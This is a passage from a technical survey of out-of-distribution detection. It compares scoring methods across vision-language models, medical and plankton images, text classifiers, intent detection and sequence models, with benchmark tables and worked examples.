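Taking the lowest percentile is not clearly the best way to combine the evidence. Two standard rules for combining p-values, Simes and Fisher, gave 29.9% and 30.0% on the same data. De la Jara and colleagues kept the lowest percentile because, with it, one unusual reading is enough to reject an image, whatever the other two are.

### Where the guard makes detection worse

The same veto does harm when one kind of evidence is uninformative. On EuroSAT, where sharpness is nearly useless, adding the guard to energy raised FPR95 from 16.8% to 24.1%. Adding it to MCM lowered FPR95 from 99.6% to 65.0%, still far worse than energy alone.

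The results on other VLMs were more mixed than those on CLIP. De la Jara and colleagues fixed all the guard's settings before applying it to SigLIP 2 and PE-Core. With MCM as the base, average FPR95 fell by 14.3 points on SigLIP 2 and 8.6 points on PE-Core, but FPR95 rose on five of the ten combinations of VLM and dataset. With MaxLogit on SigLIP 2, even the average rose, from 28.8% to 30.3%.

A larger test covered nine versions of the three VLMs, three base detectors and the same five datasets. The guard lowered FPR95 by 5.7 points on average but raised it in 55 of the 135 cases, once by 16.0 points. A protected variant, which gives the base percentile a weight of two thirds and the guard score one third, raised FPR95 in only 14 cases, by at most 1.0 point, but lowered it by only 1.5 points on average.

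A drawback of the protection is that the detector now accepts the street photograph, which the full guard rejected. The photograph's protected score is two thirds of 63% plus one third of 1.2%, or 42.4%, and the threshold for this variant cannot be above 5%.

De la Jara and colleagues developed the guard on smaller samples from the same five datasets used for the main results. The 12-point gain for MCM therefore shows that the method works on more images of the same kind, but is little evidence that it works in a new domain. They chose the protected variant's weights after seeing where the full guard failed, so the variant's low rate of harm also needs a new test. Stronger evidence comes from the guard's transfer to the other VLMs with fixed settings, and from a test, planned in advance, on two small sets of ImageNet classes. In that test, seven of eight base detectors improved by more than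 chance would explain.

### Images the model cannot classify

A better OOD score does not help much if the VLM cannot distinguish the ID classes. CLIP is only 38.4% accurate on MNIST, so even with a perfect OOD detector, most accepted digits would get the wrong label.

Industrial images present the same difficulty. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 million such images and tests CLIP on one of its simpler tasks, which involves almonds. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 20.3% of the ID images correctly, and detectors based on CLIP generally did worse than specialised ones. A CLIP-based method tuned on a few labelled examples reached 78.5% accuracy, still below an ordinary ResNet trained on the task.

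Humblot-Renaux and colleagues address this by combining zero-shot CLIP with two classifiers trained on labelled ID images. One is an ordinary ResNet, and the other is a linear classifier that takes CLIP's image vectors as input. Their method, COOkeD, averages the three classifiers' class probabilities and computes a score from the average. The table gives AUROC in percent for near-OOD images, with MSP as the score and a ResNet-18 as the ordinary classifier.

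| ID data | Zero-shot CLIP | ResNet-18 | Linear classifier on CLIP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternNet | 72.50 | 94.91 | 96.32 | 94.30 |
| Textures | 59.63 | 71.53 | 80.74 | 77.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.99 | 83.16 | 79.90 | 84.32 |
| ImageNet-1K | 75.06 | 77.66 | 76.92 | 82.22 |

The combination was best on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, but the linear classifier alone was best on satellite images and textures. On satellite images, it also raised classification accuracy from 70.1% to 99.6%. Training it takes little compute because CLIP's own weights stay fixed. For a domain far from ordinary photographs, labelling some ID images and training this one layer may therefore improve detection more than choosing among zero-shot scores.

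## Moving a score to medical and biological images

A pathology classifier may have only two or three classes, which differ in small details of a cell, and its training slides may all come from one scanner. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical image benchmarks and found that their ranking was largely the reverse of their ranking on everyday photographs.

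### The three medical benchmarks

OpenMIBOOD follows the design of OpenOOD but keeps known classes with a changed appearance in a separate group, covariate-shifted ID. It uses 14 datasets, and each benchmark takes its name from its ID data:

| Benchmark | What the classifier decides | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG (tissue slides) | Dividing cell, look-alike or neither, in human breast cancer | Same cancer, other scanners | Six other cancers, human and canine | Cervical cells and needle samples of breast tissue, with other stains |
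| PhaKIR (gallbladder surgery) | Which of six instruments is visible, or none | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments, some in other operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3 (brain MRI) | Healthy or Alzheimer's disease | Another scanner, another MRI setting | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

The CT scans show the same patients as the MRI scans, so they have the same labels. Gutbrod and colleagues still count the CT scans as near-OOD, because a classifier trained on MRI is unlikely to work on them.

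Other papers define the categories of OOD data differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses near-OOD for held-out classes from the same dataset and far-OOD for a change of imaging method. *CLASP* (2026) counts children's chest X-rays as "covariate OOD".

### How the ranking changes

The table gives near-OOD AROC in percent, with ranks among the 24 detectors in brackets. MDSEns is the original multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector, and Residual is the part of ViM that does not use the logits.

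| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 (1) | 54.48 (23) |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 (2) | 72.08 (19) |
| Residual | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 | 79.82 (3) | 48.37 (24) |
| Mahalanobis | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 (4) | 55.44 (22) |
| kNN | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 (5) | 71.10 (20) |
| SCALE | 55.71 | 38.97 | 84.32 | 59.67 (10) | 81.36 (1) |
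| ASH | 56.02 | 40.17 | 76.52 | 57.57 (12) | 79.63 (2) |
| MSP | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 (17) | 76.02 (12) |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 (22) | 76.35 (11) |

Across all 24 detectors, the two rankings have a rank correlation of −0.47. SCALE, for example, does well on ImageNet but worse than chance on surgical instruments.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each benchmark has only one trained network and a small ID test set. For PhaKIR, all 427 ID test frames come from a single operation that was absent from the training data. If that operation looks unusual, its frames will get low scores, which may partly explain why so many detectors fall below 50%.

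MDSEns also had an advantage over the other detectors because the researchers fitted its layer weights using OOD images from the same near-OOD collections as the test images. All the detectors with adjustable settings used these validation images, but MDSEns learned directly from them how to distinguish in-distribution from OOD images.

### A new tumour or a new scanner?

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the MDSEns result may also be misleading because most of the near-OOD slides in MIDOG differ from the ID slides in scanner or staining as well as cancer type. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, only two of the seven near-OOD groups, domains 5 and 7, share the ID slides' scanner, institute and staining protocol.

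Averaging the published AUROC figures separately for each kind of shift gives:

| Score | Same cancer, new scanner | New cancer, same scanner and stain | New cancer, new scanner or stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 99.2 | 72.6 | 99.5 |
| Residual | 60.3 | 59.7 | 68.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6 | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| ViM | 59.7 | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| Energy | 54.5 | 57.9 | 56.4 |
| MSP | 53.4 | 56.9 | 55.5 |

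MDSEns detects a new scanner almost perfectly and a new cancer much less well, though it is the only score in the table that reaches 60% on a new cancer alone. Mahalanobis beats energy by nine points when the scanner or stain changes along with the cancer, but the two score the same when only the cancer changes. On these slides, then, feature-based scores get much of their advantage from detecting how the image was made.

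The error rates make the difference plain. To catch 95% of the slides from one of the new scanners, MDSEns wrongly rejects 0.8% of the ID images. To catch 95% of the images of the human cancer in domain 5, it wrongly rejects 84.1%. (The paper's text defines FPR95 the other way round, as the share of OOD images accepted. But the published values are all multiples of 1/251, and 251 is the number of ID test images, so they must count rejected ID images.)

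In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) also mixed the two kinds of shift. They trained a network on images from dermatoscopes, the magnifying devices dermatologists use. The OOD images were ordinary photographs of many skin diseases, mostly from digital cameras and phones. ODIN and MSP performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 74.5% and 74.4%. A detector based on unusual activations in eight layers reached 91.0%, but Kim and colleagues used OOD images to choose its settings.

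The detectors also flagged OOD images of darker skin more readily than OOD images of lighter skin, probably because the training data contain few dark-skinned patients. Such a detector might also reject more ID images from these patients, which a hospital would need to measure separately.

### One slide, three error rates

Suppose a hospital has a classifier trained on breast cancer slides from scanner A. It then buys scanner B, whose first slide also shows breast cancer, with dividing cells like those in the training slides. The detector gives this slide a score of 0.4.

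If OOD means anything unlike the training images, the detector should reject the slide. If OOD means an unknown class, it should accept it, because the tissue is familiar. To see how this choice affects FPR95, suppose the hospital tests the detector on 300 images, with these invented results:

| Test images | Accepted at threshold 0.6 | Accepted at threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of breast cancer, scanner A | 95 | 100 |
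| 100 of breast cancer, scanner B | 5 | 90 |
| 100 of an unknown cancer, scanner A | 60 | 95 |

The definition affects both the threshold, which has to accept 95% of the ID images, and the list of errors:

| Status of the scanner B images | Threshold | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 0.6 | (5 + 60)/200 = 32.5% |
| Left out of the test | 0.6 | 60/100 = 60% |
| ID | 0.2 | 95/100 = 95% |

All three rows use the same detector and images. The new slide scores 0.4, which fails the threshold in the first two rows and passes in the third. But accepting slides from scanner B requires a threshold so low that nearly all images of the unknown cancer pass too.

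Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test corresponds to the last row. Gutbrod and colleagues argue for testing separately whether a detector can distinguish covariate-shifted images from ID ones. They reason that medical training data are often scarce, so making a classifier robust to every scanner may be harder than flagging the slides it was not trained for. Whether this hospital should reject slides from scanner B depends on how accurate the classifier is on them. If it is as accurate as before, rejecting them only creates work for the pathologists.

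### A second test of the medical benchmarks

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, compared 22 existing detectors on everyday, medical and industrial images. They also propose a new one, PRISM, which works as follows:

1. Average the activations at each of several layers, from early to late, scale each layer's vector to length one, and join the vectors together.
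2. Find the 512 directions that account for most of the variation in the ID training data.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance within those directions, and the squared length of whatever lies outside them.
4. Multiply the two numbers. A large product marks an OOD input.

Like MDSEns, PRISM uses early layers, but it needs no OOD examples. The table gives AUROC in percent. The averages include some very easy OOD collections, so they can't be compared with the near-OOD figures above.

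| Score | ImageNet-1K | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Industrial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.94 | 64.23 | 39.99 | 69.23 | 73.06 |
| Energy | 41.68 | 66.54 | 32.94 | 65.83 | 67.26 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.83 | 78.14 | 73.66 | 98.73 | 95.31 |
| GRAM | 85.61 | 89.49 | 36.46 | 99.42 | 97.55 |
| MDSEns | 54.41 | 96.87 | 98.49 | 99.89 | 93.81 |
| PRISM | 89.96 | 91.99 | 92.60 | 99.98 | 96.56 |

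GRAM's reliability across 56 differently trained ImageNet networks did not transfer to images of surgical instruments, on which it does worse than chance.

PRISM is the most consistent of the six. However, Krumpl and colleagues say they target semantic shift, while most of MIDOG's near-OOD slides also differ in scanner or stain. PRISM's MIDOG average does not show which of these differences it detects.

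Mahalanobis also beats energy in the ImageNet column, which complicates the claim that their ranking reverses between everyday and medical images. The easy collections cannot explain energy's AUROC of 41.68% there. Even if energy's AUROC were zero on a third group, its average with the near-OOD and far-OOD results from OpenOOD v1.5 would be 55%. The ResNet-50 or its training must have been different, and newer training recipes are known to harm scores based on logits. Part of the apparent effect of medical images may therefore come from the network.

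### Plankton from one bay

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) uses images from Daya Bay in China, where blooms of some species can clog the cooling systems of nuclear power plants. It divides the dataset's 92 categories into 54 ID classes, 26 near-OOD classes of less important organisms, and 12 far-OOD classes such as bubbles, fish eggs and body fragments. A second far-OOD group contains standard research datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images.

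They tested 22 post-hoc detectors on nine types of network, each trained three times. The first three columns of figures are AUROC in percent, and the last two are near-OOD error rates under both conventions for FPR95.

| Score | Near-OOD | Bubbles and particles | Research datasets | OOD accepted at 95% ID accepted | ID rejected at 95% OOD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.26 | 97.57 | 99.97 | 23.08 | 14.14 |
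| kNN | 94.85 | 95.17 | 98.13 | 32.87 | 18.83 |
| Energy | 94.73 | 87.53 | 94.05 | 23.63 | 21.46 |
| MSP | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 | 35.29 | 18.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.40 | 96.67 | 99.98 | 44.58 | 21.09 |
| OpenMax | 90.35 | 90.45 | 94.62 | 89.04 | 17.32 |
| RankFeat | 62.27 | 52.43 | 61.46 | 89.07 | 88.13 |

ViM has the highest near-OOD AUROC and RankFeat the lowest. The ranking again depends on how the test images differ from the training images. Mahalanobis is nearly perfect on the research datasets, which look nothing like plankton images, but falls slightly behind energy and MSP on unfamiliar plankton from the same collection. Similarly, on the MIDOG slides, Mahalanobis no longer beat energy when the scanner and stain stayed the same.

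A detector's rank can depend heavily on whether ID or OOD images count as positive. OpenMax, which estimates a probability for an extra "unknown" class, has the second-worst near-OOD FPR95 of the 22 detectors under one convention and the third-best under the other. Han and colleagues prefer to count ID images as positive, because images of important plankton are rare and the system should keep as many as possible.

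Small differences between scores in the table mean little, because each result uses the network that worked best for that score on the test data. Energy's near-OOD result comes from a DenseNet-121 and its far-OOD results from a vision transformer, whereas a monitoring station would have to use one network for both.

### Diseased apple leaves

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The network started from ImageNet weights and reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 93.4%. The far-OOD images were cars and textures, and the near-OOD images were flowers. Three of the methods in the table also used 1,600 outliers for training from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The figures in the table are AUROC in percent.

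| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy, post-hoc | no | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | no | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy loss | yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra OOD class | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

MSP and post-hoc energy rank most flowers as more in-distribution than apple leaves. Post-hoc energy gained only 3.4 points over MSP on cars and lost 1.1 on flowers, though Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement. A person would find cars easy to reject, but they were about as hard to detect with these scores as flowers.

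The energy loss did much better. Shah set its margins to the median energies of the network's own ID and outlier validation images instead of copying them from the 2020 paper. This was sensible because it adapts the loss to the new network's logit scale.

Shah leaves the extra OOD class out of the comparison because it needs labelled OOD data. But Outlier Exposure and the energy loss used the same 1,600 images and also treated them as known outliers. On these tests, the extra class looks like the better choice for a grower who has such images and can retrain the network. None of the tests included an apple leaf with a disease outside the training classes, which would be a harder near-OOD case than a flower and probably a more important one.

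### Which explanations have evidence

The best-supported explanation is that early layers respond to how an image was made. Gutbrod and colleagues infer this from comparing MIDOG slides from the same scanner with those from a different one. Krumpl and colleagues fitted the layer weights of MDSEns to one OOD collection at a time. The weights favoured early layers for some MIDOG collections, middle layers for some PhaKIR collections and late layers for ImageNet. Weights learned from one kind of shift may therefore fail on another.

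The PhaKIR classifier's confidence was also misplaced, averaging 94% when it labelled robotic instruments it had never seen as graspers, compared with 79% when it gave ID images that label. Energy's AUROC on these robotic instruments was 14.4%, compared with 94.8% for Mahalanobis. But kNN, which uses features from the same layer as Mahalanobis, reached only 40.9%, so using features did not by itself ensure good detection.

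A detector can also miss a change that the classifier has learned to ignore. MDSEns had an AUROC of 45.7% on frames with medium smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network concentrates on the instruments, so smoke elsewhere in the picture hardly alters its features. Their map of the pixels that influenced one prediction makes this plausible but doesn't test it across the dataset.

Gutbrod and colleagues' explanation for the overall reversal is more speculative. Medical images vary less, with a standard deviation in pixel intensity of about 0.15 in MIDOG and PhaKIR against 0.23 in ImageNet, and medical classifiers have few classes. They think this may produce compact groups of features, which would help distance-based scores, but they did not vary either factor while holding the rest constant. Results from other studies loosely fit the explanation about the number of classes, since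 energy failed with five classes of apple leaf and worked with 54 of plankton, but those studies differ in many other ways.

Han and colleagues say the small visual differences between plankton species are a major difficulty. Their results offer little evidence that this explains the ranking, because MSP and energy both had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar plankton than on bubbles and particles.

The role of pretrained features has been only partly tested. On the untouched apple-leaf network, the distance to the five nearest training images separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%, far above the result for MSP, which is 58% in the text and 41.5% in the table. The two MSP figures add up to almost exactly 100%, so one of them may have the score's sign reversed. The features contained information that the outputs had lost, but the experiment doesn't show that this information came from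 pretraining, because Shah did not train a network from scratch for comparison. Han and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, and ViM, which uses features as well as logits, still came first on near-OOD plankton.

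## Moving a score between images and text

Researchers first tested ODIN and the energy score on image classifiers, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel first tested MSP in 2016 on text and speech as well as images. They warned that "vision-only demonstrations may not transfer well to other architectures and datasets".

### The first tests on text and speech

The text classifiers were simple by current standards. One averaged the word vectors of an IMDB film review to predict whether the review was positive. MSP separated these reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%, and from snippets by professional film critics with an AUROC of 94%. On unseen topics, the AUROC was 95% for 12 held-out subjects in a collection of Reuters news stories, but 75% for five held-out newsgroups.

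The weakest result came from a network trained to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles. Its mean confidence on words from blogs was 93%, and MSP reached an AUROC of only 61%.

In the speech tests, MSP's performance depended heavily on the network. The first was a recurrent network, which reads a recording in sequence. At most moments it confidently predicts a "blank" symbol, meaning no new sound, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left the blank's logit out of the softmax. MSP then separated clean speech from speech with restaurant noise with an AUROC of 98%. On the same task, the AUROC was 68% with a second network, which classified short frames of sound one at a time. That network's error rate was about 30% with or without the noise, so its softmax probabilities contained little sign of the change. Adding a module trained to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones raised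 the average AUROC on this network from 80% to 97%.

### What changes when the input is text

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a feature vector for each. A headline may have ten tokens and a film review several hundred, but the last layer takes a single vector. The network therefore averages the token vectors or uses the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text. The scores are then computed as they are for images.

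ODIN's change to the input has no direct equivalent in text, because a word cannot change by a small fixed amount as a pixel value can. A developer could shift the token vectors instead, or use only ODIN's temperature scaling. Discrete inputs are an advantage for creating training outliers. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* that replacing words in ID sentences can produce good outliers if someone filters them carefully. Adding noise to pixels has worked less well for images.

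Most text classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a large collection of text. Lang and colleagues cite a comparison in which pretrained transformers detected OOD text best, while older types of network often did worse than chance. Fine-tuning, or further training on the ID data, does not always help. In another study they cite, pretrained networks detected OOD text from a very different dataset better without fine-tuning.

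Researchers who work on text usually call covariate shift, such as a change of style, "background shift".

### New topics and new styles

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two detectors that respond to different parts of a text. One was MSP, computed with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned as a classifier. The other used GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the ID texts and used the geometric mean of its token probabilities as the score:

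s(x) = exp[(log p_1 + ... + log p_n)/n]

Here p_t is the probability that the model gives to the t-th of n tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the score is 0.1. Taking the geometric mean stops long texts from scoring lower just because they have more probabilities to multiply. The paper calls this score perplexity, but that name usually refers to its reciprocal.

To see why the detectors differ, suppose "beautifully" is four times as common in positive film reviews as in negative ones, while "film" is equally common in both. If the two classes are equally frequent and no other word matters, an ideal classifier gives "the film is beautifully made" an 80% probability of being positive. Replacing "film" with "novel" leaves this at 80% if "novel" is equally rare in both classes, so MSP doesn't change. The language model's score falls because the model gives "novel"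 a low probability.

The table shows AUROC in percent for eight of the 14 tests. SST-2 has single sentences from film reviews, Yelp has reviews of businesses, and DBPedia has descriptions from Wikipedia. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, in the classifier's accuracy between OOD and ID texts.

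| ID data | OOD data | Main shift | MSP | Language model | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 | – |
| Four DBPedia classes | Other ten classes | semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 | – |
| SST-2 | Yelp | covariate | 57.5 | 98.7 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | Yelp | covariate | 67.1 | 77.9 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | covariate | 85.9 | 98.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | covariate | 78.7 | 94.6 | −22.6 |
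| RTE | SNLI | covariate | 45.1 | 81.2 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | covariate | 76.5 | 68.0 | −8.3 |

MSP did better than the language model on both semantic tests, but the language model did better on 11 of the 12 covariate tests. Whether MSP failed in those 11 depends on what the detector is for. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on its own test data, so rejecting those reviews would only have created work. MSP was poor at detecting unfamiliar style but a fair guide to whether the style was causing errors. Across the 12 covariate tests, its AUROC was at least 75.6% in the five where accuracy fell by more than six points, and at most 67.1% in the other seven.

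The language model does badly on some OOD texts. Its AUROC was 19.6% on MNLI examples with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, because language models give high probabilities to repeated phrases. Its AUROC was 4.5% on another set, in which the two sentences in each example were nearly identical except that one contained a word and the other its opposite. MSP was close to chance on both sets. A density model for images had a similar problem with pictures of house numbers, to which it almost always gave higher likelihoods than to images from its own training domain.

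### Image scores on text classifiers

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran et al. (2023) took eight post-hoc detectors from image research and tested them on RoBERTa classifiers. They trained each classifier five times and kept the settings recommended in the original papers.

The table gives AUROC in percent. The first column averages six tests in which a classifier trained on the newsgroups for one broad subject, such as sport, received posts on another. The second averages six tests with reviews from IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp. The last two columns use news headlines on seven topics as ID data. KL-matching compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, and DICE uses only part of the last layer's weights.

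| Score | New subject | New source of reviews | Other news topics | Headlines with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.0 | 81.9 | 74.2 | 59.0 |
| Energy | 95.7 | 81.3 | 77.6 | 60.1 |
| ReAct | 95.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 60.0 |
| GradNorm | 95.2 | 72.2 | 77.2 | 60.5 |
| KL-matching | 78.2 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 50.6 |
| DICE | 53.3 | 47.8 | 58.2 | 51.2 |
| ViM | 98.1 | 91.2 | 79.9 | 60.7 |
| kNN | 96.6 | 92.3 | 80.1 | 67.6 |

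Only kNN beat MSP in all 20 of the study's tests. ViM beat MSP in 18 and lost twice, both times when the classifier was trained on headlines of about ten words and tested on reviews averaging more than 100. Baran and colleagues therefore suspect that ViM is sensitive to text length.

None of the eight scores detected scrambled headlines well, although a person would reject them at once. Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifier's output depends mostly on which words are present and little on their order.

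They also found that energy, ReAct and GradNorm beat MSP only under semantic shift. For energy, another possible explanation is that all the review classifiers had just two classes. With two classes, MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the average logit hardly varies between inputs, energy also depends only on that gap, and the two scores rank inputs in the same order. In the six review tests, their AUROCs differed by at most 1.1 points.

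*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. They trained text classifiers on three datasets with 9 to 15 classes, then again on only two classes from each, and used sentences from a large mixed corpus as the OOD text. For RoBERTa trained on nine categories of patent, the AUROC was 85.8% for energy and 70.2% for MSP. With two categories, it was 88.2% for energy and 89.7% for MSP. Reducing the number of classes shrank energy's lead over MSP in all six combinations of dataset and pretrained network, and MSP did better in four of them. The number of classes therefore affects which score is better, even when the OOD text comes from the same source.

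In the same study, the ImageNet ranking was a poor predictor of results on text. ASH, one of the two best scores on OpenOOD's ImageNet test, beat MSP in only 7 of 16 combinations of text dataset and network, while Mahalanobis, one of the weakest on ImageNet, beat MSP in all 16. However, someone who downloads a finished classifier may not have the training data that Mahalanobis and kNN need.

Even MSP's results vary with how the classifier is trained. With SST-2 as the ID data and Yelp as the OOD data, Arora and colleagues report an AUROC of 57.5%, while Baran and colleagues report 75.7%. Both used the same size of RoBERTa but trained it for different lengths of time and with different learning rates.

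### Requests that an assistant does not support

A voice assistant or customer-service system often starts by classifying the user's intent, such as checking a balance or booking a table. It also has to detect requests that match none of the intents it supports. These requests are a semantic shift, often a subtle one, because users phrase them much like supported requests.

*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) tested the energy score on CLINC, a dataset of requests that cover 150 intents and average nine words. Its test set has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 unsupported ones. The classifier was a recurrent network. LOF is a score that compares the density of training examples around an input with the density around its neighbours. Recall is the share of unsupported requests caught, and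 F1 combines recall with the share of rejections that were correct. Both are in percent.

| Score | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.40 | 44.86 |
| LOF | 58.32 | 59.28 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.14 | 65.79 |
| Energy | 68.10 | 69.64 |

These figures imply that MSP caught about 414 unsupported requests and wrongly rejected roughly 430 supported ones. Energy caught 681 and wrongly rejected about 275. F1 depends on each detector's threshold, so part of the gap may come from the choice of thresholds. But energy made fewer errors of both kinds, which changing a threshold alone would not usually achieve. The large number of intents may also help explain energy's large advantage, since it can lower the MSP of ID inputs, as in the terrier example.

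The energy score worked best at temperatures between 0.5 and 1, close to the value of 1 recommended for images, though the logit scales may differ.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues also trained the network with 100 labelled unsupported requests. For each pair of a supported and an unsupported request, their loss is

max(0, m + E(x_in) − E(x_out))

where m is a margin that they set to 19. Unlike the 2020 energy loss, with its two fixed margins, this one depends only on the difference between the two energies. It raised F1 to 74.06%. Adding an extra class for unsupported requests, with the same 100 examples, gave an F1 of only 31.08%. An extra class was the best method in the apple-leaf tests, but with far more outliers and far fewer known classes.

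### Why averaging the tokens loses evidence

A model that summarises or translates text has no fixed list of classes, so MSP and energy do not apply in their usual form. An earlier method averages the token vectors of the input or output and measures the Mahalanobis distance between this average and the average over the training texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can fail completely.

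Suppose each text has two tokens with two features each. Every ID text has the token vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The ID and OOD texts share no token vectors, but each text averages to (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. It learns a vector w, called a query, and calculates a weight for each token vector z_t:

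a_t = exp(β w·z_t) / [exp(β w·z_1) + ... + exp(β w·z_n)]

Here w·z_t is the sum of the products of matching entries, and a larger β concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. The detector then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the weighted average of w·z_t over the tokens of the text.
2. Calculate the same quantity over all the tokens in the ID training texts together.
3. Square the difference between the two.
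4. Repeat this with many different queries and add up the squares. A large total marks an OOD text.

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products for an ID text in the example are 2 and −2, with weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average is 1.93. The training texts together give the same value, so the ID text's squared difference is zero. For the OOD text, both products are zero, so the weighted average is zero and the squared difference is 3.72. This pooling therefore separates the OOD text from the ID text, which the plain average did not.

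Training chooses queries that make the squared differences small on ID texts. Queries of zero would also make them small, so the loss subtracts the logarithm of each query's squared length. With β = 0, every token gets the same weight, and if there are also as many queries as features, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance of the average.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles and on one that translates English into French. The table gives average FPR95 in percent, with ID as the positive class. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map ID texts close to a single point. Perplexity here measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output, whereas Arora and colleagues measured the probability of the input.

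| Detector | Evidence | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | input tokens | 39.69 | 80.49 |
| kNN | input tokens | 60.56 | 80.27 |
| Deep SVDD | input tokens | 27.84 | 83.12 |
| AP-OOD | input tokens | 4.67 | 75.25 |
| Perplexity | output probabilities | 63.21 | 77.08 |
| AP-OOD | output tokens | 16.26 | 70.37 |

Detecting OOD inputs matters in practice for summarisation, because models trained on BBC articles sometimes respond to a CNN article with only "All images are copyrighted". For a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of OOD inputs accepted fell from 74.2% with the best earlier detector to 12.9% with the new one. kNN, the most reliable score on text classifiers, was the worst of the four scores that used the summariser's input tokens.

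In translation, the best detector still accepted 70% of the OOD texts. Perplexity was more competitive there than in summarisation, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to the number of good outputs each task allows. A sentence has relatively few good translations, so uncertainty about the output may mean that the input is unfamiliar. In summarisation, a model can be unsure of the wording even when the article is familiar, because many good summaries are possible.

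AP-OOD also worked on sound. With recordings of seven kinds of machine as ID data and of eight other machines as OOD data, its FPR95 was 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for MSP.

### Large language models

Deciding what counts as OOD is harder for a large language model. Hofmann and colleagues note that companies often keep the training data secret, and that the data are so broad that text outside them is difficult to find. They add that training has several phases, so it is unclear which data define the ID distribution. They tested AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, which has the same basic design as a large language model but only 160 million parameters, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on the largest models.

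An undetected OOD input can also do more damage in a model that writes text. Lang and colleagues note that errors can build up as the model generates text token by token, whereas a classifier makes a single decision. They add that new tasks keep appearing after a model's training data cutoff.

Defining ID data more narrowly avoids some of these difficulties. A company that uses a language model to answer questions about its products can treat those questions as the ID data, whatever else the model saw in training. The multiple-choice task in Marín's experiments, described earlier, was narrower still. In both cases, one can collect ID examples and test a score on them.

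### From genomes and text to images

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a score for genomic sequences and images together. They found that the densities from a generative model can mislead because they include background statistics that have little to do with the class. Their remedy was to compare the model with a second one that captures the background:

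s(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

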